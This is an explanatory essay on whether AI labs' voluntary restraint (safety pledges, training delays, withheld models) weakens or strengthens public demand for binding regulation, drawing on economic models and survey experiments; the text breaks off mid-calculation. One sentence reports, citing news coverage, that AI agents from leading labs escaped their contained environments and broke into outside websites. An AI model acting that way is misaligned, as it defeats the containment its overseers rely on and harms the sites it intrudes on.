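# Does Visible Self-Restraint by AI Labs Reduce Public Demand for Regulation?

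## What the question asks and how it could be answered

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called labs, sometimes limit themselves in ways that no law requires. They sign safety pledges, pause the training of a model, or withhold a finished model from the public. Announcing these steps could lead people to want either stricter or looser government control of AI.

Restraint can lead people to trust the labs, and if the labs police themselves well, a law looks less urgent. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and President Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But a company that holds back its own product also signals that the product is dangerous. After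 the lab Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws, from general release, the Just Security essay *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* described the public as "relieved—rather than protected". On that reading the restraint is itself an argument for law, because no regulator could have forced Anthropic's decision and the next lab might decide differently.

### Terms

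Four terms need fixing, because people on all sides of the AI debate use them loosely.

- Self-restraint is a company limiting its own conduct beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed in November 2026 that the company had put off training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise of self-restraint that no law enforces when the company makes it. The September accord is one: the signatories promised, among other things, to bring in an independent external auditor, and Trump called the promise "morally binding".
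- A withholding decision is a lab's announced choice not to release a model or method, or to give it only to selected users. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and would not publish their methods.
- Binding regulation means rules that a public authority sets and backs with penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges developers of the most capable models to disclose what those models can do.

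"Binding" describes who enforces a rule, not how much it requires. Just Security points out that SB 53 gives regulators no power to stop a release. A lab that withholds a model may therefore be doing more than the law would have required.

Voluntary commitments can also be written as a step toward law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the 2023 White House commitments, which 15 AI companies signed, were meant to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Not all commentators have read the accord as a step toward law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Londoño (2026),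 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, largely welcomed it as a path toward a self-regulation standard.

Self-restraint by AI labs that is meant as a stopgap until binding regulation arrives could end up replacing it. Whether it does depends partly on how the restraint affects public demand for regulation, meaning how strongly people support binding regulation and how much they will do to get it.

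### Three possible answers

Self-restraint might lower demand for regulation, an effect called substitution or, among legal scholars and economists, crowding out. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe a long-standing worry that corporate initiatives crowd out public regulation. They add that few scholars had asked whether such initiatives do so by changing what voters want.

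Self-restraint might instead raise demand for regulation, an effect called reinforcement or crowding in. People might learn from it that the danger is real, or see that a rule is workable because some firms already follow it, and then want the rule extended to every firm.

Restraint might also leave average demand for regulation unchanged, and the average alone wouldn't show why. People may never hear of the restraint. They may hear of it but not believe it. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the labs were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, and voters with the same suspicion might not change their views. Or some people may become calmer while others become more alarmed, and the two effects may cancel out.

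None of the three is good or bad in itself. Substitution could leave the public better off if the voluntary effort is real and costs less to run than a law would, a possibility Dana and Nadler acknowledge. It could also leave the public with nothing more than an announcement. Judging whether the public is better off requires a view of what the law would have achieved, which is a separate question from whether people stopped asking for it.

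Any of these answers also needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison can reverse the result. A study could have three groups: one hears nothing about AI, the second hears that a lab discovered a dangerous ability in its model and released the model anyway, and the third hears that the lab discovered the same ability and withheld the model. The third group might well want regulation more than the first, because it has learned of a danger, and less than the second, because it has learned of a responsible company. Someone who compared the third group with the first would report reinforcement, and someone who compared it with the second would report substitution. Comparing the third group with the second isolates the effect of the restraint. Comparing it with the first measures the effect of the whole announcement, including the news of the danger, which is closer to what happens when such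 news breaks.

AI labs have often combined their restraint with a request for law, which also makes the effect of restraint harder to isolate. Amodei, for example, confirmed the six-week delay and argued in the same essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A reader whose support for regulation rises after that essay may be responding to the delay, the danger that prompted it, or Amodei's call for a law.

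### Opinion, action and law

The phrase "public demand" also covers three separate outcomes: public opinion, which pollsters measure; the willingness of activists and officials to act, for example by organizing a campaign or drafting a bill; and the laws that pass. Self-restraint could affect any one of these without affecting the others. This is why Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials rather than assume that one group would represent the rest.

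Opinion and action come apart mainly because of cost. Telling a pollster that AI needs stricter rules takes a few seconds. Getting those rules takes evenings, money, and attention that could go to something else, and if the law passes, people who did nothing enjoy it just as much. Let *b* be what a law is worth to a person, *p* the chance that this person's effort decides whether it passes, and *c* the cost of the effort. The person will back the law in a poll whenever *b* is above zero, but on a purely self-interested reckoning will work for it only if

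*p* × *b* > *c*.

For most people *p* is tiny, so nearly all supporters don't campaign. People also campaign out of duty or anger, or because their friends do, so this calculation only partly explains who takes part. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) bases a theory on the burden of taking part. It treats going into politics like a firm's entry into a new market: people do it only when the benefit to them outweighs the burden.

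A poll can therefore miss substitution entirely. Suppose an organizer values a law at 1,000 hours of their own time, thinks a campaign has a one in a hundred chance of tipping the outcome, and would have to put in eight hours. The expected gain is ten hours, so the organizer acts. If the companies then adopt a voluntary code that delivers a third of the law's benefits, passing the law would add only about 667 hours of value. The expected gain falls below seven hours, so the organizer stops, but would still tell a pollster that they support the law.

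Whether AI laws pass depends on much besides public demand. Just Security blames the stalling of AI bills in the US Congress on partisanship, fear of losing a race with China, and disputes over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In California, the governor's veto ended SB 1047, a more ambitious bill than SB 53. VandeHei and Allen observe that eleven weeks after Amodei published an essay calling for oversight, in September 2026, there were still no new laws. The president opposed new AI regulation throughout that time. Given such obstacles, we can infer little from the lack of new laws about whether the public had lost interest.

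Self-restraint can also forestall a law, meaning prevent or weaken one that would otherwise have passed, even if no one in the public changes their mind. For example, a legislator who never wanted the bill can point to the industry's code as a reason to wait.

### Why the historical record is hard to read

Companies tend to restrain themselves when a law is threatened, rather than at random times. This makes it hard to answer the question by looking at past cases of industry self-restraint and checking whether demand for regulation then rose or fell.

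Economists have studied this reverse causation extensively. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm that regulates itself to preempt a public regulator. Maxwell and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on American releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more where the threat was greater. If firms generally behave this way, restraint and demand for law will rise together across history even if restraint has no influence on demand.

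The autumn of 2026 fits the description, since public fear came before the labs' voluntary commitments. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the September accord came amid mounting calls for tighter guardrails, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting that produced it as an effort to address Americans' fears about the technology. A common cause is also plausible, because alarming events can both frighten the public and make labs more cautious. ABC News reports that in the months before the accord, AI agents from leading labs escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and broke into outside websites.

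This problem can create a false impression of reinforcement and, worse, hide real substitution. Suppose 60 percent of people want a binding law, an alarming incident alone would have raised that to 75 percent, and a well-publicized industry accord limits the rise to 70. Polls would show a ten-point rise after the accord, even though the accord lowered support by five points. Pollsters would miss that effect because they couldn't measure what support would have been without the accord.

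Historians can partly work around this. Internal documents sometimes reveal why a company acted. Historians can also sometimes compare two states or countries that faced the same scare when only one got a voluntary code. And they can look at what companies do once the threat of law fades, because restraint that disappears with the threat was probably a response to it. None of this supplies the missing 75 percent, though, and with only a handful of industries to compare, people can usually fit more than one explanation to the same events.

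### What a survey experiment can settle

Survey experiments can supply that missing number. A researcher recruits, say, 2,000 people and randomly assigns half to read that a lab has withheld a dangerous model. The other half reads the same story, except that the lab releases the model. Everyone then rates their support for a licensing law. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in their politics, their trust in companies and everything else, and both face the same threat of regulation in the outside world. A difference in their answers too large to be luck must come from the one detail that differed.

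This is a between-person design, in which the researcher compares different people. People vary widely in how much they like regulation to begin with, and that variation can hide a modest effect. A within-person design removes this variation by comparing the same person's answers before and after they receive the information. In a common hybrid, everyone answers the question first and is then randomly assigned what to see before answering again. According to earlier calculations cited in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), a study that asks only once needs around 1,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect one fifth the size of the usual spread in answers, while one that asks twice needs roughly 200 to 600.

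When people are asked the same question twice, their first answer may affect their second. Jordan and colleagues list the traditional worries: the first question primes people to think about the topic, people want to look consistent, and people guess what the researcher wants and go along with it. In a study of labs and regulation, these could bias the results in different ways. Someone who has just said that they strongly favor an AI law may feel silly backing down two minutes later because of one news item, which would hide substitution. Someone who notices that the question is being repeated may conclude that the news item is supposed to change their answer, which would exaggerate whatever effect they think the researcher expects.

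Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults and found that asking twice shrinks effects slightly, but they still recommend it for most purposes. A harder case is the design in which everyone sees both versions of a story, half of them in each order. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that combining the two halves gives the right average effect only if whatever carries over from the first story to the second is equally strong, on average, in both orders. That is doubtful here, because reading about a reckless lab may affect how people see a careful one much more than the other way round.

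Even a flawless survey experiment leaves a lot open. It shows the news to people who might never have noticed it and measures their reaction minutes later, with no campaigner or politician arguing the other side. It usually records what people say they want, not whether they would act on it, unless the researcher also gives them something to do, such as signing a petition. Experiments on AI faced another difficulty by late 2026. Many people in any comparison group would already have heard about real pledges and withheld models, which would make a new example look less influential than the first ones were. Most of the existing experiments also concern pollution and other environmental issues, where the harms are familiar and the companies rarely ask for tighter rules.

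The other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps. Theory can specify when substitution or reinforcement should appear, and so which details of a voluntary effort matter. Opinion surveys about AI measure how much demand for regulation exists, although a single poll cannot show what produced it. The histories of the chemical industry and of online platforms cover years and end in actual laws, which no experiment does, but their causes are hard to separate, as described above. The record of the AI labs themselves is the most direct evidence but also the shortest, and in it the restraint, the danger and the lobbying nearly always occur together.

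## Theories of why voluntary restraint might weaken or strengthen demand for law

Economists have mostly treated voluntary restraint as a strategic move by firms facing a ​regulator or people who might campaign against them, and their models mainly concern actions, such as whether anyone organizes a campaign. Political scientists and legal scholars have studied what people conclude when they hear that a company has held back, and their accounts concern the opinions people would give a pollster.

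### Restraint that stops a campaign

In the forestalling model of Maxwell and colleagues (2000), the firms in an industry first choose how far to restrain themselves. The public sees the result and decides whether to campaign for a law, which means spending resources to learn about the issue, find allies and organize them. If people campaign, both sides lobby and a law may pass; otherwise the voluntary level stands. The firms foresee this, so they look for the least restraint that makes a campaign not worth the resources it would take.

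Some made-up numbers illustrate the logic. Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign costs 30 and succeeds half the time. A failed campaign leaves the voluntary level in place, and that level is worth *v* to the public. Campaigning then brings an expected 50 + 0.5*v* − 30, and staying home brings *v*. People campaign only if

50 + 0.5*v* − 30 > *v*,

which holds when *v* is below 40. Restraint worth 40 is therefore enough to stop the campaign, although it delivers well under half of what the law would. The law would still add 60 on top of it, so a poll would miss the change.

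The firms' restraint deters people from campaigning even though it makes campaigning more rewarding, since those who campaign and lose still keep *v*. It raises the payoff from campaigning by only half of *v*, but raises the payoff from staying home by all of *v*. In ordinary models of market entry, an established firm instead keeps a rival out by making entry less rewarding.

More generally, if the law is worth *b* to the public, and a campaign for it costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the restraint needed to stop the campaign is *b* − *c*/*p*. The table holds *b* at 100 and varies *c* and *p*. Its last column assumes that each unit of benefit to the public costs the firms one unit, and leaves out what they would spend on lobbying.

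| Cost of a campaign | Chance of success | Restraint that stops it | Firms' expected burden if they offer nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | 50% | 80 | 50 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 75% | 60 | 75 |
| 30 | 30% | 0 | 0 |

A campaign that costs 50, or has only a 30 percent chance of succeeding, isn't worth starting, so the firms don't need to do anything. If it costs 10, the firms would have to give the public 80 to stop it, and they would rather risk the campaign unless lobbying would cost them more than 30. Forestalling a campaign makes the most sense when campaigning is expensive but still worthwhile.

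The model also suggests that forestalling a law is good for the public. With no voluntary offer, people in the first example would campaign, expecting protection worth 50 minus 30 for the effort of campaigning, a net gain of 20. With voluntary restraint worth 40, their expected protection is lower, but they don't campaign, so they keep the full 40. Restraint can't leave the public worse off in this setup, because people can still campaign, and they have the voluntary protection even if the campaign fails.

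Thomas Lyon, one of the model's authors, made the same case for a general audience in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the policy magazine *Regulation*. Lyon argued that activists who hold off on pushing for regulation keep their resources and can use them later if the industry's efforts fall short. They might even win stronger rules by building on what the firms have already done.

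The argument is sound, but it measures the public's gain against what people could expect to win by campaigning. If organizing is very hard, they could expect to win very little, so even a very small concession counts as an improvement.

### Promises that firms may not keep

The welfare argument also assumes that the restraint is real. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, objected that almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding, and built a model in which firms can break them. A regulator and a polluter agree on a target. If the polluter misses it, the regulator's only remedy is to go to Congress and ask for a law, which takes time and which the polluter will lobby to weaken. The polluter therefore keeps the promise only if

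cost of keeping it ≤ *δ* × (cost of obeying the eventual law + cost of lobbying),

where *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the firm cares about future costs relative to present ones.

Suppose the law would cost the firm 60 and the lobbying 10. A patient firm, with a *δ* of 0.9, keeps any promise that costs up to 63, which is more than the law would cost. An impatient firm, with a *δ* of 0.5, keeps promises that cost only up to 35. It might still sign one that costs 50, with no intention of keeping it, because signing postpones the law.

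In this model, lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so a firm that expects a weak law has less reason to comply. In the published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant (2007) concluded that such agreements can work better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily, and advised using them selectively.

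Suppose, in the worked example, that the firms promise restraint worth 40 but have only an even chance of delivering it, so the promise is worth 20 on average. People who take it at face value don't campaign and get 20 on average, the same as they would have got by campaigning if the firms had promised nothing. If they had known the odds, they would have campaigned and got an average of 50 + 10 − 30 = 30.

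Lyon would presumably reply that the public can campaign once the promise fails, but that works only if the second opportunity is about as good as the first. If a scandal has faded by then and the chance of success has dropped from 50 to 25 percent, a campaign would have an expected benefit of 25 and a cost of 30, so nobody would start one even though the firms are now doing nothing. A firm may therefore be able to forestall a law by fooling people only until they are no longer angry enough to win.

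The basic model treats the industry as a single actor, but in practice a firm can stay out of a voluntary effort and still benefit if that effort prevents a law. Glachant notes this temptation to free-ride but sets it aside. Free-riding also affects whether the public wants a law, because restraint by one firm out of ten removes little of the harm. Consistent with this reasoning, Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments that voluntary efforts weakened demand for regulation most when every company in the industry joined.

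### Restraint that invites a law

A firm can also restrain itself because it wants a law. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes a government that would like to require a cleaner technology but fears that it costs too much. Two firms know the true cost, and one can adopt the technology more cheaply than the other. If that firm adopts it voluntarily, the government infers that compliance is affordable and makes the technology compulsory. The firm's own costs may rise, but it gains overall because its rival's costs rise more.

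The government would ignore an announcement by the leader that the technology is cheap, because the leader profits from the mandate either way and would say the same if the technology were expensive. Adopting the clean technology before the mandate is more convincing because it costs the leader more when the technology is expensive.

In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled here, the leader earns 100 when there is no rule and neither firm goes clean. If the technology is cheap, going clean early costs the leader nothing, and the mandate raises its profit to 156. If the technology is expensive, going clean alone cuts its profit to 56, and the mandate would raise it only to 127. Bluffing that the technology is cheap therefore costs the leader 44 before the rule arrives and gains it 27 afterwards, so it pays only if the period after the rule counts for at least 1.65 times as much as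 the period before. If the later period counts for less than that, the government can trust the signal; if it counts for more, the leader sometimes bluffs, and the government may impose a rule that does more harm than good.

This works only under conditions that Denicolò calls restrictive. The leading firm has to gain from the mandate despite its own higher costs, and it has to care enough about future profits. The rule has to be worth having when compliance is cheap but not when it is expensive. The government has to be pessimistic enough that it wouldn't have acted without the signal.

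Real cases resemble the model. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline and asked California's air regulator to base its new standard on it. Arco then supported the 1992 rules that the refiners' trade association strongly opposed. Lyon's article in Regulation describes a larger example. In 1988, after new evidence that chemicals called CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, the chemical company DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and DuPont had a substantial lead in substitutes. By June 1990 governments had tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on such chemicals, from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out, and many people credited DuPont's pledge with contributing to the change.

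A law that follows voluntary restraint doesn't by itself show that the restraint prompted it. As Denicolò concedes, the firms may have tried to forestall the law and failed, or may have succeeded in making it weaker than it would have been. The firm's own preference is better evidence. A firm trying to forestall a law would prefer that none pass, whereas a firm that is signaling may lobby for one. By that test, Amodei's call for a legal mandate, in the same essay that confirmed Anthropic's six-week delay, looks more like signaling. The call is equally consistent with a wish to bind competitors and with sincere worry about competitors who won't hold back. The delay also lacks the central feature of the model, since putting off a training run does little to show that such delays are inexpensive.

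In this model, only the government has to notice the signal. But voters don't know what compliance costs either, and they could draw the same inference from the same conduct.

### Weaker standards and longer waits

A leading firm can also influence what a law requires. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell model two firms that sell products of different quality, which can mean environmental performance, while the government prepares a minimum standard. The summary of an earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), explains why firms would dislike a strict standard. Such a standard pushes both firms to improve, which makes their products more alike and forces the firms to compete on price, and consumers gain more than the firms lose.

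If the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the government acts, the government sets a weaker standard and society is worse off. This is probably partly because a strict standard normally pushes that firm to improve too, but can't once the firm has built its product, so a strict standard achieves less. Lutz and colleagues therefore warn against long delays in writing standards. Public demand for regulation could stay the same, but the resulting law would require less.

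Delay is the main theme of Egorov and Harstad's model of a firm, a regulator and a group of activists. Both the regulator and the firm prefer self-regulation to public regulation, which adds paperwork and monitoring, but the firm would most like to do nothing. The regulator waits if it expects the firm to act soon, and the firm has no reason to act while the regulator waits. In the only stable outcome, each side acts at an unpredictable time and is just likely enough to act at any moment that the other is willing to wait.

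In the model, that wait averages just under three years if the discount rate is 5 percent a year and the extra burden of public regulation equals a quarter of the regulator's benefit and a quarter of the firm's basic cost of compliance. If both fractions are a half, the average wait is almost seven years. If the firm had no way to regulate itself, the regulator would step in at once. So the possibility of self-regulation alone delays protection, even though no one has made a false promise or changed their mind about the law.

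Activists can shorten the wait with a boycott, but its effect depends on whether a regulator is ready to act. Egorov and Harstad find that without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts. With an active regulator, a boycott makes public regulation more likely but doesn't change the firm's rate of self-regulation. This is because the regulator's willingness to wait already determines how often the firm acts, so any extra pressure has to change the regulator's behavior instead. This result is fragile because it depends on players being exactly indifferent between two choices, so it deserves less weight than the finding about delay.

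Egorov and Harstad (2018) argue in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* that competition also matters. When Greenpeace organized a boycott of Shell in 1995 over its plan to sink an oil storage platform, drivers could easily fill up elsewhere. Shell's sales at German stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and the company gave in. Nestlé, which dominated its market, withstood more than a decade of boycotts over infant formula until regulators in many countries stepped in. It is hard to say which case AI labs resemble more, because only a few labs are at the frontier but users can switch chatbots in minutes.

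### From strategy to opinion

In all these models the public's underlying wants are fixed, or the public doesn't appear at all. To predict a poll or a survey experiment, one needs an account of how restraint changes what a person thinks a law would do. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, uses a compact one, which Kolcava had developed earlier with two colleagues:

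*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*)).

- *R* is a person's demand for one more unit of government policy.
- *L* is how much firms are already doing voluntarily, as the person sees it.
- *P* is how much good the person thinks an additional unit of policy would do. Demand rises with *P*, and *P* falls as *L* rises, because less of the problem remains.
- *M* is what the person thinks the next step would cost companies. Demand falls as *M* rises, and *M* rises with *L*, because firms have already taken the easy steps.

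Suppose supermarkets have voluntarily cut their plastic packaging by half. A law now has less plastic to remove, and what remains is probably the packaging that is hardest to replace. The effect of restraint on demand is the sum of the two routes:

d*R*/d*L* = (∂*R*/∂*P*)(d*P*/d*L*) + (∂*R*/∂*M*)(d*M*/d*L*).

Each product multiplies a positive number by a negative one, so both are negative. Under these assumptions, restraint can only reduce demand for regulation.

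Demand for a law depends on *perceived* restraint. Kolcava splits *L* into how effective people think firms' efforts are and how credible they find them. Most people can't check a company's claims, so they rely on shortcuts, such as asking whether the company profits from doing what it promises. An accusation of greenwashing, or making exaggerated or false environmental claims, should lower both parts of *L* and so raise demand for a law.

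Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, leave room for effects in both directions. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for corporate efforts of this kind.) They propose that voluntary efforts could change four beliefs:

- Company credibility. People may come to trust the company more. Whether this helps or hurts a bill would depend on whether the company supports it, since trust could make its advice more persuasive either way.
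- The need for a law. If companies are already fixing the problem, a law seems less necessary.
- The feasibility of a law. If a company already does what a law would require, the law seems more workable, and the company seems less likely to fight it.
- The seriousness of the problem. People may reason that a company wouldn't spend money on a trivial problem, or they may take its calm handling of the problem as reassurance.

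The feasibility channel contradicts Kolcava's assumption about *M*, which is that each step makes the next one look more expensive. Someone who had greatly overestimated the cost might lower their estimate after seeing a company comply. This is the signal Denicolò describes, except that a voter receives it instead of a government. The seriousness channel can likewise reverse the effect on *P*, because a law does more good if the danger is larger than people had thought. Both reversals require people to learn something new. People learn little from restraint on a familiar problem with well-known remedies, so substitution should be more common there.

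Because the channels affect demand in different directions, Kim and colleagues expect the overall effect to be small and to depend heavily on context. The effects can cancel out within a single person, who now thinks a law is both more workable and less urgent. Researchers can distinguish such a person from someone who ignored the news by measuring these beliefs separately in experiments.

### Commitments and withheld models compared

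None of these theories was developed for AI, so applying them to AI labs is inference, but they suggest that a voluntary commitment and a decision to withhold a model should affect public opinion quite differently.

| Channel | Voluntary commitment | Withholding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Company credibility | Small rise, if people expect the lab to keep its word | Larger rise, because the lab has already given something up, unless people suspect a publicity stunt |
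| Need for a law | Falls, especially if the whole industry signs | Falls a little, because other labs remain free to release similar models |
| Feasibility of a law | Rises, because companies have accepted specific steps that a law could copy | Rises a little, because it shows that a lab can hold back a finished product |
| Seriousness of the problem | Changes little, because most promises are general | Rises, often sharply, because the lab describes a particular danger |

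On this reasoning, an industry-wide commitment is more likely to weaken demand for law. Like the restraint in the forestalling model, it covers many firms and addresses the problem without drawing much attention to a new one. One lab's decision to withhold a system is more likely to strengthen demand, because it reveals a danger without removing it.

The entries for credibility are the least certain because two plausible reasons to believe a company conflict. People believe a company when restraint is good for its profits, according to Kolcava's shortcut, but when restraint is expensive, according to the logic of signaling. The conflict is smaller if the two apply to different kinds of restraint. A commitment concerns future conduct, so people have reason to ask whether keeping it will be profitable. A decision to withhold a model has already been made, and its cost is evidence that the lab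 meant it. That evidence helps only if people think there was a cost, and those who suspect that the model wasn't ready or that the lab wants publicity won't think so.

The reinforcement prediction applies mainly when people who have read about a lab's restraint are compared with people who have heard nothing of the danger. If they are compared with people who have read that the lab released the model anyway, the remaining effects are mainly greater trust in the lab and a slightly weaker sense that a law is needed. These effects would point toward substitution unless the lab uses that trust to argue for a law.

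Some announcements combine the two forms of restraint. A safety framework is a commitment to withhold or safeguard models that cross certain thresholds. When a lab invokes its framework to hold a model back, people learn both that the danger is real and that the lab's own system caught it. The danger then seems more serious, possibly much more, and regulation seems less necessary, possibly much less. The theories give no way to calculate which change would be larger.

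## Experiments in which voluntary action lowered support for regulation

Malhotra and colleagues tested directly whether voluntary action by companies lowers public support for a law. Between 2013 and 2016 they asked more than 7,000 Americans how much they supported strict environmental laws, described voluntary steps that the companies might take, and then asked again. Support fell by as much as 20 points on a 100-point scale. A later replication attempt was less successful, but these are the most detailed experiments in which voluntary action reduced support for regulation.

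In these experiments, people wanted the law less, whereas the forestalling model predicts only that they will stop campaigning for it, even if they still want it.

### How the experiments worked

On plastic packaging, for example, participants first read that some people want to ban plastic food and drink containers because they harm the environment, while others say a ban would raise food prices. They said whether the government should impose the ban. They then read a scenario in which all food and beverage manufacturers voluntarily put at least 70 percent recycled material in their containers, and answered the same question. Other participants, chosen at random, read a version with 30 percent instead of 70, or with half of the manufacturers instead of all. Everyone then read a second scenario that switched the share of manufacturers, from all to half or from half to all, and answered a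 third time.

This design varies two features of a voluntary effort. Its breadth is the share of firms that join, and its depth is how far the effort goes beyond what the law already requires. The six issues looked like this:

| Issue | Proposed law | Shallow voluntary action | Deep voluntary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
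| Car fuel efficiency | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified foods | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonic insecticides, which may kill bees | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees |
| Plastic packaging | Ban on food and drink containers | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
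| Wind turbines | Ban where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) set these levels after looking into what companies were already doing (*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*). Most makers of packaged goods used well under 10 percent recycled material, so even the shallow promise would have at least tripled that share. For cars, however, the shallow promise was close to the average that federal rules already required.

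Participants answered on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 100. One step on the original scale equals about 17 points, so a 20-point fall means the average answer moved a little more than one step, for instance from somewhat favoring a ban to being undecided.

### How far support fell

Four groups took part in the main experiments. Two were activists: people affiliated with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organization, and people who had signed an online petition urging Congress to act on climate change. The third was a sample of the general public, and the fourth was government officials, about three quarters of them local, such as mayors and council members.

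| Group | Participants | Fall if all firms act, deep | Fall if all firms act, shallow | Fall if half of firms act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 2,374 | 20 | 14 | 2–3 |
| Petition signers | 1,722 | about 18 | about 11 | 0–1 |
| General public | 1,708 | 10–11 | 10–11 | 2–3 |
| Government officials | 923 | 11 | 9 | about 1 or less |

Support fell by the most points among the activists, the Audubon affiliates, but they also started highest, at 69, compared with 50 for the public and 39 for officials. Relative to those starting levels, deep action by a whole industry lowered support by 29 percent among Audubon affiliates, 28 percent among officials and about 21 percent among the public. It's somewhat surprising that activists' support fell by as large a share as officials' did, since people who campaign on these issues might be expected to be the most suspicious of companies.

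Wind turbines were an exception, possibly because the proposed ban would have protected birds but limited clean energy, which many of the same people want. Support for the ban may therefore have depended less on what the wind companies did.

Only about 9 percent of the officials whom the researchers emailed and 16 percent of the petition signers completed the survey. Few of the officials would ever vote on a national ban, although Malhotra and colleagues found that the effect did not vary much by level of government.

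The researchers also checked whether asking the same question repeatedly had produced the result. In March 2018 they ran two more experiments, one on insecticides with 2,016 people and one on tuna with 2,012. Some participants answered both before and after reading about the voluntary action, while others answered only afterwards. Support for regulation fell by about the same amount either way, so the repetition probably made little difference.

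### Why breadth mattered more than depth

Whether all or half of the firms took part affected support for regulation much more than how much each firm did. The public reacted about equally to deep and shallow efforts. Depth did affect activists' support, but less than the share of firms taking part.

The study's design explains part of the difference between the effects of action by all companies and action by half of them. Each participant read about both, and the text about half the industry said that the other companies were doing nothing. Among Audubon affiliates who read about half the industry first, deep action by half the companies lowered support for regulation by 6 points compared with the baseline. It had almost no effect among those who had just read about deep action by every company.

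The cleanest comparison uses only the first issue and first scenario each person saw, when they had nothing to compare it with. There, action by half the industry lowered support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon affiliates and 4 among officials, while action by the whole industry lowered it by 17 to 19 points among affiliates and 9 among officials. Industry-wide action still had the larger effect, but partial action had more effect than the averages in the table suggest.

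The design may also have understated the importance of depth. For a given issue, each participant saw either 30 or 70 percent recycled content, and would need to know current practice to judge whether 30 percent was a lot. The same problem would arise with AI, because few people can tell whether the tests a lab promises to run on its models are demanding, while anyone can understand that every major lab has signed.

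In October 2016 the researchers examined breadth more closely with a new group of 608 officials, using four of the six issues. The last column of the table shows how large the fall would have been if it had been proportional to the share of firms taking part.

| Firms taking part | Fall in support | Fall if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 13 |
| 95% | 8 | 12 |
| 75% | 5 | 10 |
| 55% | 1 | 7 |

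Raising participation from 95 percent of firms to all of them lowered support for regulation nearly as much as raising it from 55 to 95 percent. The effect of this final increase to full participation varied by issue. On fuel efficiency, support fell by 6 points when 95 percent of car companies took part and by 15 when all did, whereas on plastic packaging it fell by 10 and 11 points.

This may be because officials thought it unfair to let some firms escape the cost, or because they expected the holdouts to undercut everyone else until the effort collapsed. A law would fix both problems. Malhotra (2019) made the related suggestion that people may see a voluntary effort as a true substitute for regulation only when the whole industry takes part. Concern about the remaining harm can't easily explain the result, because a few holdouts would usually do only a little of the damage.

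If this carries over to AI, a pledge with a few conspicuous holdouts should weaken demand for regulation much less than a complete one. But the effect would depend on how complete people think the pledge is. Participants in the experiments were told exactly how many companies had joined. Someone who hears on the news that the top technology companies have signed a safety accord, as six did in September 2026, might think the whole industry has signed. They might react quite differently if they learned which developers had not.

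### From opinion to political power

A ten-point fall in support could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how evenly matched the two sides are. To explore this, Malhotra and colleagues simulated different balances of power among the groups and calculated how often supporters of regulation would win.

The falls reported above are enough to show how such a calculation works. Suppose Audubon-style activists hold 40 percent of political power, and the public and officials hold 30 percent each. Weighting each group's support by its share of power gives

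0.4 × 69 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 39 ≈ 54,

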